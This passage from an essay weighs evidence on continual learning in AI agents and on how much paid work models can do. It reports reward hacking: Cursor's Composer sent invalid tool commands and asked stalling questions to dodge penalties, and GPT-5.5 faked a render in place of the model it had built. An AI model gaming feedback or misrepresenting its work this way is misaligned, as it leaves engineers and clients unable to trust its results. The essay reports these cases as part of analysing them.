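The best system kept the whole history, and it gained only about a quarter of what was possible. Specialised memory systems mostly did worse, although Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4 and the notepad did slightly better with Gemini, by less than the margin of error. With GPT-5.4, keeping the whole history cost $18.40 per run, which is not much more than the notepad ($14.30) and far less than ACE ($62.80).

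This is probably because a system has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need. Asawa and colleagues found that stored notes often contained false generalisations or outdated beliefs, and that agents held on to early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them. Keeping the whole history at least preserves the evidence needed to correct a mistake.

But these sequences had at most 90 tasks, and the advantage of keeping everything must shrink as a job outgrows the context window. Notes may also preserve knowledge better when conditions change. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad kept more useful knowledge than any other system, while the whole history was better for adapting to the new conditions. A job that lasts for months requires both retaining knowledge and adapting. In one field, disease outbreak studies, none of the systems learned much, although experts had judged the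 pattern learnable. No system updated its weights, so the results can't show whether doing so would have worked better.

Notes can even make an agent perform worse. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over two days as an intern at a simulated company, with duties such as attending meetings and auditing transactions. Between the two days, the agents received feedback on what they had missed and wrote down lessons. The second day had the same kinds of task in the same order, but with different people, files and figures.

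GPT-4o completed 42% of the checkpoints on the first day and 36% on the second. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 36% to 33%. Both did worse on easy tasks and slightly better on hard ones. Fu and colleagues explain that an agent would write a lesson about the step it had missed, then fail at a different step the next day. On easy tasks it had made few mistakes to learn from, and the few lessons it wrote could mislead it. No control group faced the second day without notes, so the second day's tasks may just have been a little harder by chance. Both models were also old by 2026, and a newer model might write better lessons.

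The most informative result came from a follow-up experiment, in which hints from people raised GPT-4o's score on a set of hard tasks from 24% to 83%. Lessons it wrote itself added only about four points, even after several rounds. The hints were about the very tasks it was doing, which is a big advantage over notes from the day before, but GPT-4o could clearly act on good advice that it couldn't produce itself. In the bank experiment, too, lessons based on somebody else's corrections helped more than lessons the agent worked out alone. This suggests that the main weakness of stored notes is that the model writes poor ones, and that a frozen model could learn much better from a colleague's explanations than from its own experience.

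### Five assignments in a row

The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* look more like a job. In one, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of a processor design. It lists the bug fixes in the newer version that affect the team's chip, then uses the list to find out why a counter gives wrong readings. It then adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares the result for a security review and documents the faults for customers. The agent's weights stay fixed throughout, but it keeps its files from one assignment to the next and can carry its notes over to later tasks.

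Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5 passed the most assignments of the 17 systems tested. With feedback after a failure and one more attempt, it passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 28 of the 120 sequences (23.3%). Without feedback and a retry, it passed 42.2% of the assignments. The median gain from feedback and a retry across all the systems was 5.3 percentage points.

The team ran no reset control, so these scores don't show how much the systems learned. The 5.3 points don't show it either, because they combine the effects of feedback and a second try. An agent may succeed on a second try simply because its choices are partly random.

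The scoring also makes success look rarer than it is. It counts unreached assignments as failures, and it requires an agent to satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 19 items for the first assignment and 37 for the fifth. An agent that forgot nothing and got each item right 98% of the time, independently, would pass a 19-item list 68% of the time and a 37-item list 47% of the time. Low scores on the later assignments may therefore reflect longer checklists more than poor memory.

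The harness does affect results on the benchmark. Six of the models ran in two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With feedback, they passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in the first and 16.8% in the second. Because the weights were the same, the difference came from the software around the model. Better note-keeping may explain some of the gap, but the harnesses also differ in other ways. The top score means that an employer could expect the best system tested, working alone, to complete fewer than a quarter of such five-part projects. This is well short of job-level generality, whatever the reason for the failures.

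### Learning quickly and keeping what was learned

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a set of interactive games that test learning within a single session. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things out. People can solve all of them, but in March 2026 the best score for a leading AI model was 0.5%.

The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on its standard harness by September. On a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the same model scored 99.9%. The standard harness is fairer for comparing developers, but the 37-point gap suggests that better handling of context can greatly improve what a frozen model learns during a session.

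This weakens the claim that a frozen model can use only the skills it had at release. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, so some of the progress could be narrow automation. If so, training before release taught the models how to explore an unfamiliar game, which is the kind of broad skill Patel's critics hope for. However, games give quick, clear feedback, which other work may not provide. For example, a host who stops listening halfway through a cut may not say why.

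A high score on ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't require a system to remember anything after the game ends. An editor who learned the host's taste perfectly every morning and forgot it every night would do well on such a test. To measure whether knowledge lasts, a test has to repeat the same problems later, as Continual-ARC does with simpler puzzles.

Fast learning can partly make up for poor retention, though. If a model can work out an unfamiliar game in one session, it might also relearn the host's taste each morning by rereading his old corrections alongside the episodes they refer to. With a complete record and a context window large enough to hold it, the model wouldn't need good notes. By the estimate above, six months of the podcast would fit, but the coding agent would fill the window in two weeks and then have to rely on its own notes, which current systems don't write very well.

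## What would updating the weights add, and what makes it hard?

An agent that has filled its context window could train on the old material before discarding it, which would be continual learning in the strict sense. If the coding agent stored each fortnight's lessons in its weights, it would have its whole window free for the next fortnight and depend less on good notes.

In his June 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel argues that people learn this way, compressing their experience instead of storing all of it, and he thinks compression helps us generalise. He mentions people who can recall tables of random numbers years later but have trouble with abstractions and metaphors. Such rare cases are weak evidence about language models, but experiments can test whether training on experience makes a model better at unfamiliar tasks in a way that notes don't.

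### Notes against weights

Continual-ARC, the test with recurring grid puzzles, includes this comparison. Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to imitate a stronger one, GLM-5.3 Flash. Qwen played each puzzle itself. GLM, which had expert instructions that Qwen never saw, supplied its own reply at each point Qwen reached. Between puzzles, training moved Qwen's replies closer to GLM's by adjusting an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to Qwen's frozen weights.

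In the final test on 100 puzzles of unfamiliar kinds, Qwen spent 29% less on wrong answers and examples than without the training (95% interval 23–35%). None of the systems that kept notes or programs saved a measurable amount on these puzzles. In one run, GLM solved 98% of the earlier puzzles and Qwen was given all of GLM's programs and notes, but these didn't help Qwen with the unfamiliar kinds either.

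This is good evidence that training can teach something current notes don't, and it fits the bank experiment, where stored lessons hardly helped with new tasks. But part of the gain came from learning to use the harness. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in the harness and 31 without it. After training it solved 47 to 52, so it must have learned something about the puzzles as well.

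The main limitation is that a laboratory's best model has no stronger model to imitate, and the versions that Lenton and colleagues tried without such a teacher failed. Training also had no clear advantage on familiar kinds of puzzle, where it saved 57% and a library of stored programs saved 65%. A firm with repetitive work might do just as well with the stored programs.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, removed the teacher. They used the same small model on 109 tasks in four settings, including one software project and one financial database. The agent learned only from its own attempts and the feedback on them, and its score on each task came from attempts it made before learning from that task. These are the average success rates, using the best way of choosing which past attempts to keep in context:

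| What carries over between tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Past attempts, kept in the context window | 49.4% |
| Weights trained with GRPO | 37.0% |
| Weights trained by self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Past attempts in context, plus GRPO | 51.6% |

Context alone did much better than training alone. Adding GRPO to the best context method gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. But GRPO raised the average for the other three context methods too, one of them by 6.3 points.

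On the database tasks, agents learned how the database worked from the past attempts in their context, while training seems to have preserved their habit of checking. With only past attempts to learn from, they increasingly submitted an answer without running a single query to explore the data. When Mirtaheri and colleagues added GRPO, the agents went back to querying as the series went on. An editor needs both kinds of learning, and these results suggest that a frozen model could get most of the benefit from past attempts in its context.

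The experiment also made training easier by having the agent attempt the same task 16 times in parallel in every round. GRPO updated the weights by comparing those attempts. A podcast host publishes each episode only once, so there would be no parallel attempts to compare.

### Why new training damages old skills

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many skills. Each update changes the weights to reduce the error on the new material, and ordinary training doesn't include a penalty for damaging other skills.

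Researchers have several remedies, each with a drawback. They can mix old examples into the new training, which means keeping the old data. They can penalise the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, as the β term in RLVR does, but this also slows new learning. They can restrict updates to an adapter or a few of the weights, which limits how much the model can change. Or they can train the model on its own attempts instead of somebody else's text, so that each update starts from something the model already does.

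A remedy for forgetting can also make it harder to learn that something has changed. The eight-method study *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) shows this with Qwen3-8B. One method, which I'll call anchored training here, trains the model on new material while pulling it towards the answers of its previous version. No method did best on every kind of change:

| What changed | Did well | Did badly |
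|---|---|---|
| The field: software tools, then finance, then biology | Anchored training | Rewriting the instructions |
| Individual facts on Wikipedia | GRPO | Anchored training |
| Slow trends in company filings | Anchored training | GRPO and rewriting the instructions |

After the three fields, only anchored training left the model at or above its original score in each. On Wikipedia, however, anchored training lowered the model's score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers think that mixing new facts with old beliefs corrupted both. GRPO did better there, but its average gain was only 1.6 points.

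From each company filing, the model had to predict whether the firm's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. A filing contains very little information about this, so a correct guess is often luck. GRPO rewards lucky guesses along with good ones, and the accuracy of the model trained with it fell.

The podcast editor faces all these kinds of change in one job. A system that learned through its weights would have to tell them apart and update differently for each, or use one method that handles them all. The results come from one small model, and the same methods might work better on a larger one.

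### What Cursor learns from its users

At least one company, Cursor, already trains a released model on its customers' behaviour several times a day. Cursor makes a code editor, and its Tab model suggests the next edit as the user types. Jain (2025) says in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, the figure Patel also uses.

The reward depends on whether the user accepts a suggestion. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

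0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor collects the responses, updates the weights and releases the new version, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply about the same number of accepted suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model mainly learned to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected.

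This is continual learning in the strict sense, provided that the model keeps its earlier abilities. But all users share one set of weights and one objective, and each cycle covers at least 25 million requests, at a rate of 400 million a day. If the podcast host made 20 corrections to each of his fifty episodes a year, he would need 25,000 years to make that many. His corrections contain more information than a yes or no, and Cursor may not need all those requests, but the gap is far too large for the same method to work for him.

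Updating the weights is hard because training is sample-inefficient. Within a session, a model can learn from one rewritten paragraph, but training normally needs many examples to change the weights reliably. A single job supplies very little data, so Patel sees continual learning and sample efficiency as closely connected problems.

Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that uses billions of tokens from users' sessions. In a comparison on live users, the improved model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, and the gains are modest for so much data. Jackson and colleagues say each update needs a large batch because the feedback is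 noisy. A user may reject good code because she has changed her mind, or accept bad code without reading it.

The model also learned to exploit the feedback. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward. A podcast host with a personal model would have no engineers watching for this, and might notice only that his editor was asking a lot of questions.

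### A separate learner for each customer

Storing separate weights for each customer need not take much space. Suppose one layer of a model contains a 4,096-by-4,096 table of weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter like the one Mirtaheri and colleagues trained describes the change to this table with two 4,096-by-32 tables, which together contain 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Customers can share the original model and add only their own adapters.

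Giving each customer a full copy of the model would cost much more, because each copy would need its own space on the chips and might sit idle most of the day. With shared weights, a provider can process many customers' requests together.

Updating and testing the adapters is probably harder than storing them. Cursor tests every new version of Composer before release because an update may make the model worse in unexpected ways. A provider that updated 100,000 customers' adapters every week would have to run such tests 100,000 times a week. Choi's concern about models that change after release suggests that safety tests have the same problem.

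Learning from several users together can also help. When Lenton and colleagues trained one adapter on puzzles from two users instead of one, the saving on unseen puzzles rose from 29% to 40%, though training on puzzles from four users gave no further improvement. A provider could combine the two approaches, learning general skills from all its customers and local habits from each one. Jackson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Three months later, Patel wrote that no model had yet learned different things for different users while deployed.

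### A model as its own teacher

On-policy self-distillation tries to turn one session into many useful training signals. It relies on the fact that a model often does a task better after seeing relevant material in its context window. Training then teaches the model to behave the same way without the material. For the podcast, it could work like this:

1. The host and the model spend a week on an episode, and the harness keeps a record of the corrections.
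2. The training program runs two copies of the model. The student sees only a new task, such as "make a first cut of this interview". The teacher sees the same task and the record of the week.
3. The student attempts the task.
4. The teacher goes through the student's attempt. At each token, it works out how likely it would have made each possible choice.
5. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

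"On-policy" means that the student makes the attempts. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), the extra context changes how the teacher evaluates an attempt, while the student learns to act without that context.

Suppose the student gives a 60% probability to a cold open, and the teacher, which has read that the host dislikes them, gives it 5%. The training measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree:

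0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 1.14

If training lowers the student's probability to 20%, the gap falls to about 0.14. The same calculation applies at every token of the attempt, so the student can learn a lot from a single attempt.

The alternatives use the week's record differently:

| | Imitating the transcript | RLVR | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training encourages | Reproducing what people and the model wrote | Whatever passed the check | What the model would do after reading the record |
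| How much feedback | Every token | One reward per attempt | Every token |
| What it needs | A transcript | A checker and several attempts | A model that learned the right thing from its context |

Patel argues that imitating the transcript is a poor way to learn a job, because people improve by keeping a few insights from each day, not by memorising everything that happened. RLVR concentrates on what led to success, but it needs a way to check for success, which the host's taste doesn't provide. Patel suggests that the host could give the week a thumbs up, and the model would then distil what it had learned.

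*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence. The teacher was the model itself, shown an expert's example answer instead of a long session. On tasks that required choosing the right software tool, the model succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time with the example, so the model without the example could learn from the model with it. The researchers then trained one model on three skills in turn: chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. With ordinary fine-tuning on the experts' answers, each skill got worse once training moved on to the next, but with self-distillation the model kept the earlier skills while it learned the later ones.

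The teacher's closeness to the student probably explains this. The fine-tuned model ended up almost twice as far from the original model's behaviour as the teacher was (1.26 against 0.68 on the same kind of measure as above). The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and needed a model that was already good at in-context learning. On the chemistry questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with this method than with fine-tuning, but a 7-billion-weight model did four points better and a 14-billion-weight model seven points better. Leading models are much larger, so they might benefit more.

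In the same paper, researchers also tested the model on new facts about natural disasters that happened after its training. The model answered 89% of questions fully correctly after self-distillation, compared with 80% after fine-tuning. The original model scored 91% when the researchers gave it the right article. Moving these facts into the weights freed space in the context window but didn't improve the answers.

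Later studies are less encouraging. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. They compared GRPO with SDPO, a version of self-distillation in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt. SDPO was better at first, reaching 56% on mathematics against 45% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, its scores had fallen to 34% on mathematics and 10% on tool use, where the untrained model had scored 49%. GRPO finished above the untrained model in every category.

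Wang and colleagues trace this to the dense feedback that makes the method attractive. When every token is a target, training also reinforces the teacher's odd phrases and mistakes. If the teacher's weights follow the student's, those mistakes can return in the next round of training, and the performance of one such version fell almost to zero. This counts against Patel's claim that self-distillation, like RLVR, changes the model only as much as necessary.

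Gains from updating the weights may also not generalise. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (2026) tested two methods on small models and found that the gains did not consistently extend to unseen problems. Most of the gains came from overfitting or from drawing out ways of reasoning that the model already had. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison, self-distillation alone scored slightly lower than no learning at all.

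These findings conflict less than they seem to. Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation with ordinary fine-tuning and gave the teacher a correct example for every question. Wang and colleagues compared it with GRPO, which already causes little forgetting, and gave the teacher less reliable help. A podcast host's feedback over a week would be less reliable still, with half-explained complaints and changes of mind. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy examples and users' conversations to future work, so their results don't yet show that the method would work on the job.

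Self-distillation is also limited to passing on what the teacher has learned from its context, and better training wouldn't change that. The method could help a great deal with the shortage of space in the context window, but it does less for the saxophone problem, where the context doesn't convey the skill.

### Practising in simulation

Patel's more speculative idea is dreaming, in which the model practices in simulations it builds itself. Dreaming could in principle go further, because the model could discover things that its context never contained.

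Something similar works in games. Patel says that EfficientZero, a program that plays Atari games, would probably beat a human novice if each had two hours with an unfamiliar game. It simulates dozens of steps for every step it takes in the real game, using computation to make up for scarce experience. But a game has fixed rules and a score that the program can learn to predict. A podcast simulator would have to predict this host and his audience, so it would have the same weakness as a simulated jury.

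Cursor's engineers can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but Jackson and colleagues found the user much harder to model, which is why they train on real users. A model might therefore learn to handle the host's software through simulated practice before it could learn his taste that way.

One customer would also have to pay the whole cost. Under the assumptions that Erdil and colleagues used for ordinary training tasks, 64 attempts at a task cost $480. At that rate, a hundred practice tasks a week would cost $48,000, far more than an editor's wages. A short clip needs fewer tokens than those tasks, though, and prices may fall.

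### What might still be missing

Researchers disagree about which obstacle matters most. Sutton and Javed think forgetting can be fixed. Patel doubts that the architecture is the main problem, since several ways of storing long experience more compactly already exist. He suspects that developers lack the right training objective. In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik called for a different architecture. The experiments fit Patel's suspicion fairly well, because changing the objective while keeping the same model greatly changed how much it forgot. They don't rule out that a better architecture would help, since they all used ordinary language models.

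Solving these problems might still not produce general ability. Pretraining gives a model broad but fairly shallow competence, and RLVR adds much deeper skill in the fields that developers choose. Continual learning might adapt a model to its job only at the shallow level. The model would learn the firm's customs, software and people, which employers would value, but it wouldn't get much better at difficult work outside its training. To gain deep new skills by itself, it would have to decide what to practise, build the practice tasks and check the results, as developers do now.

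Experience may matter more than this objection implies. An agent that remembers why its last three attempts failed can take on longer projects and learn things from them that short tasks don't teach. Cursor's models improve through use, but its engineers still choose the reward and fix it when the model finds a loophole. As long as people have to do that for each kind of work, learning through weight updates will itself depend on a form of narrow automation.

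## How much paid work can today's models do without continual learning?

Nearly all of today's models work with frozen weights, so their record on paid work shows how much they can do without continual learning in the strict sense. Scores vary widely between tests, with the best model matching professionals about three-quarters of the time on one and about one time in six on another.

### Single documents

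*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of how well models do paid work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company gets a request for a quote and has to find the prices in a spreadsheet, look up the relevant World Health Organization standards and send back an Excel file. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. The tasks cover 44 mainly digital occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year, which Mechanize estimates is about a sixth of all American pay.

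For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). OpenAI has since built a second version of the benchmark with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), but the tasks are different, so the gain can't be added to the 74%.

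A model's work can lose to a professional's and still be useful. When experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic".

GDPval's prompts contain nearly all the context the model needs. The benchmark leaves out work that depends on a lot of unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or conversations with other people. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested prompts that were 42% as long on average, without details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these and had trouble inferring the missing context. The researchers didn't report how much worse people would have done with the shorter prompts, but the podcast host's instructions to his editor are probably more like these than the originals.

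Even with full instructions, a 74% success rate doesn't save 74% of an expert's time, because she has to check the work. If she tries the model once and does the task herself when the result isn't good enough, then

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time

where w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. On average, the expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's version, and GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes to produce it. With w at 39%, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the expert gets through her work only 1.12 times as fast. If w were 74%, she would be about 1.85 times as fast. A model that never failed would make her only 3.6 times as fast if she still reviewed everything.

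Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people's work often needs review too. This calculation ignores that review and the cost of a disastrous mistake. I expect on-the-job learning to matter here, because a manager usually checks a new employee closely at first and then less and less. A manager can less easily relax the checks on a model that repeats in month six a mistake somebody corrected in month one.

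### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 240 finished freelance projects, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to an existing voiceover. On average, the projects took professionals 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost $633. Three evaluators compare each AI version with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

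When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent successfully completed 2.5% of projects. Within eight months, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the best current model might do better.

Part of this rise came from better harnesses and bigger budgets. Brand and Burnham write that the first agents had one hour for each project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a spending limit of $30. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours and $150, and a second agent criticised its work as a demanding client would. An employer could buy the same setup, so the higher score reflects a real gain in what agents can do, but it overstates how much the models improved.

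Models do much worse on these freelance projects than on GDPval, and the type of work is a better explanation than missing context. Both tests supply all the information the worker needs, but GDPval mostly asks for text and office documents, whereas the freelance projects involve more video, 3D models, architecture and design. Of the early agents' submissions, 46% were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete. In one typical failure, an agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

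Some later failures are harder to spot. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to fake the photorealistic picture that was supposed to show that model. Six months with the same client wouldn't obviously fix this, but training in environments with architecture software might. The low score on this index is therefore mostly evidence of missing skills that narrow automation could still supply, and it provides little evidence about continual learning.

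But developers would need a good checker for those environments. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and compared them as a client would. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25%, so training against this judge would encourage reward hacking.

### Finding what matters

Office workers rarely get everything they need in one folder, so the data supplier Mercor built APEX-Agents to test models on tasks where the relevant files are mixed with irrelevant ones. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and each takes an expert about two hours. For example, a model might have to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a file system that also contains another client's papers and other countries' privacy rules. An AI judge marks the answers against a rubric.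 The best score in February 2026 was 30%, but reviewers had deliberately made the tasks harder for models, so the score is a limited guide to how models would do at ordinary office work.

Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel's *GDPx* (2026), a newer test, makes the search much harder. It covers eleven fields where they expect AI to earn the most, including chip design, finance, law and software. In a finance case described in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files.

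Claude Opus 5.5 came first on GDPx in early November with 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that every model scored zero in law and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by the end of the month.

These results don't mean that AI can do only 12% of valuable work. The test has 206 tasks, fewer than twenty per field on average, and its designers meant it to be difficult. The 14 companies that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI developers, so they benefit if buyers think models still have a lot to learn. Safety filters also lowered some scores. Without the three fields where the filters intervened, GPT-6 Astra would have beaten Opus 5.5 in the early November results.

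| Test | Typical work | Context | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A document or spreadsheet, about 7 hours | Supplied in full | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A freelance project, about 29 hours | Supplied in full | 15.8% (mid-2026) |
| APEX-Agents | A banking, consulting or legal task, about 2 hours | Mixed with irrelevant files | 30% (February 2026) |
| GDPx | A long assignment in a high-value field | Sometimes spread over thousands of files | 12% (early November 2026) |

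How much work a model appears able to do also depends on whether the scoring gives partial credit. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 professional assignments from 55 branches of industry. Gemini 4 Carbon fully passed 45.9% of them but averaged 77.4% with partial credit, so an employer would have a lot of small repairs to make. Results are similarly mixed in real use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

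METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

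A model with a long time horizon in software can't necessarily do equally long tasks in other fields. GDPval scores fall as tasks get longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, models did about as well on projects that took people a long time as on short ones. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a professional but still hard for AI, while a model can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. We therefore can't assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do two days of work in any given job.

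### What clients and employers did

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and their hourly rate became a better one.

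Other figures show a steeper fall at the cheap end of the market. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). An outside firm found that postings for writing fell by 32% in 2025 and for translation by 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, but the whole market fell by 19.1%, so some of the decline may have nothing to do with AI.

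Much of this happened while the best agents could do only 2–4% of the Remote Labor Index projects to a professional standard, but clients didn't always need that standard. Someone who used to pay $50 for a poster may be content with a slightly worse one that costs nothing. Demand has also moved towards other kinds of project. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours.

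AI has clearly increased how much code people produce at software companies. He and colleagues (July 2026) found that pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program) per developer reached 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

A rough calculation can reconcile the first two of those figures. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else. If coding is a share *c* of the work behind a release, output grows by a factor of

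1 ÷ (1 − *c* + *c* ÷ 2.8)

which equals 1.3 when *c* is about 36%. The rest of the work would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what breaks. More activity isn't the same as faster coding, so the 36% is only illustrative.

Surveys of other businesses show wider use of AI without a matching rise in profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The US Census Bureau, which also surveys small firms, found that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August.

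### Missing abilities or slow adoption?

Dwarkesh Patel thinks models have had little economic effect outside coding because they can't do most of the work. In his December 2025 essay, he calls it "cope" to blame slow adoption instead. Firms hire people all the time, he argues, and skilled immigrants find a place in a new economy at once, an example he takes from the researcher Steven Byrnes. An AI with a person's abilities should be even easier to take on. It could read all the firm's messages and documents within minutes, and the firm would already know from other copies how well it worked, so hiring it would be less risky than hiring a stranger.

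Others expect adoption to take time even when a technology is very capable. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change too. A firm adopting AI may also have to redesign its workflow, negotiate access to confidential data and decide who answers for the AI's mistakes.

Patel's comparison would be convincing if the AI were just like a person. A less human system could be very useful and still fit badly into a job designed for a person. A commenter on the same essay notes that people tend to misunderstand things in predictable ways, while it is hard to know when an AI will be reliable. Even if such a system's work is good on average, its users need time to learn what to delegate to it and what to check.

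But this can't be the whole explanation, because some customers have almost nothing to reorganise. Patel, for example, wanted his podcast tools to work and still paid people to do the tasks. Upwork clients can switch to a chatbot in an afternoon, and many who needed writing seem to have done so. Adoption looks fast where the model can do the job and the buyer is free to choose. I think Patel is largely right about small businesses, and that delays matter more in hospitals, banks and other large or heavily regulated organisations.

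Even then, the missing ability may not be continual learning. The agents that delivered eight seconds of video lacked a more basic ability. Patel himself expects that after major progress on continual learning, people will discover other abilities that AI needs before it can automate all knowledge work.

Patel also pointed to revenue, writing that the laboratories earned four orders of magnitude less than knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in September 2026. A single source told Reuters that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If these unconfirmed figures are roughly right, the gap is now closer to two orders of magnitude. Patel had expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, along with significant progress on continual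 learning. Revenue seems to be growing faster than he expected, while continual learning is still weak.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per GDPval task, compared with $361 for an expert's time. If competition keeps prices close to costs, models could do a lot of work and bring in very little revenue. Patel expects competition between the labs to stay fierce, which weakens his argument from revenue.

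Better data could separate the two explanations:

| Comparison | If missing abilities are the main limit | If slow adoption is the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The same model after more time in one firm | Results stay about the same | Results improve |
| A better model with the same procedures | Results improve quickly | Results hardly change |
| New firms designed around AI and older firms | Similar results | New firms do much better |

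If results improve over time with the same model, either the staff or the system might have learned. A firm could test which by wiping the AI's notes in half its teams, chosen at random. If the improvement remained in those teams, the staff had learned rather than the system.

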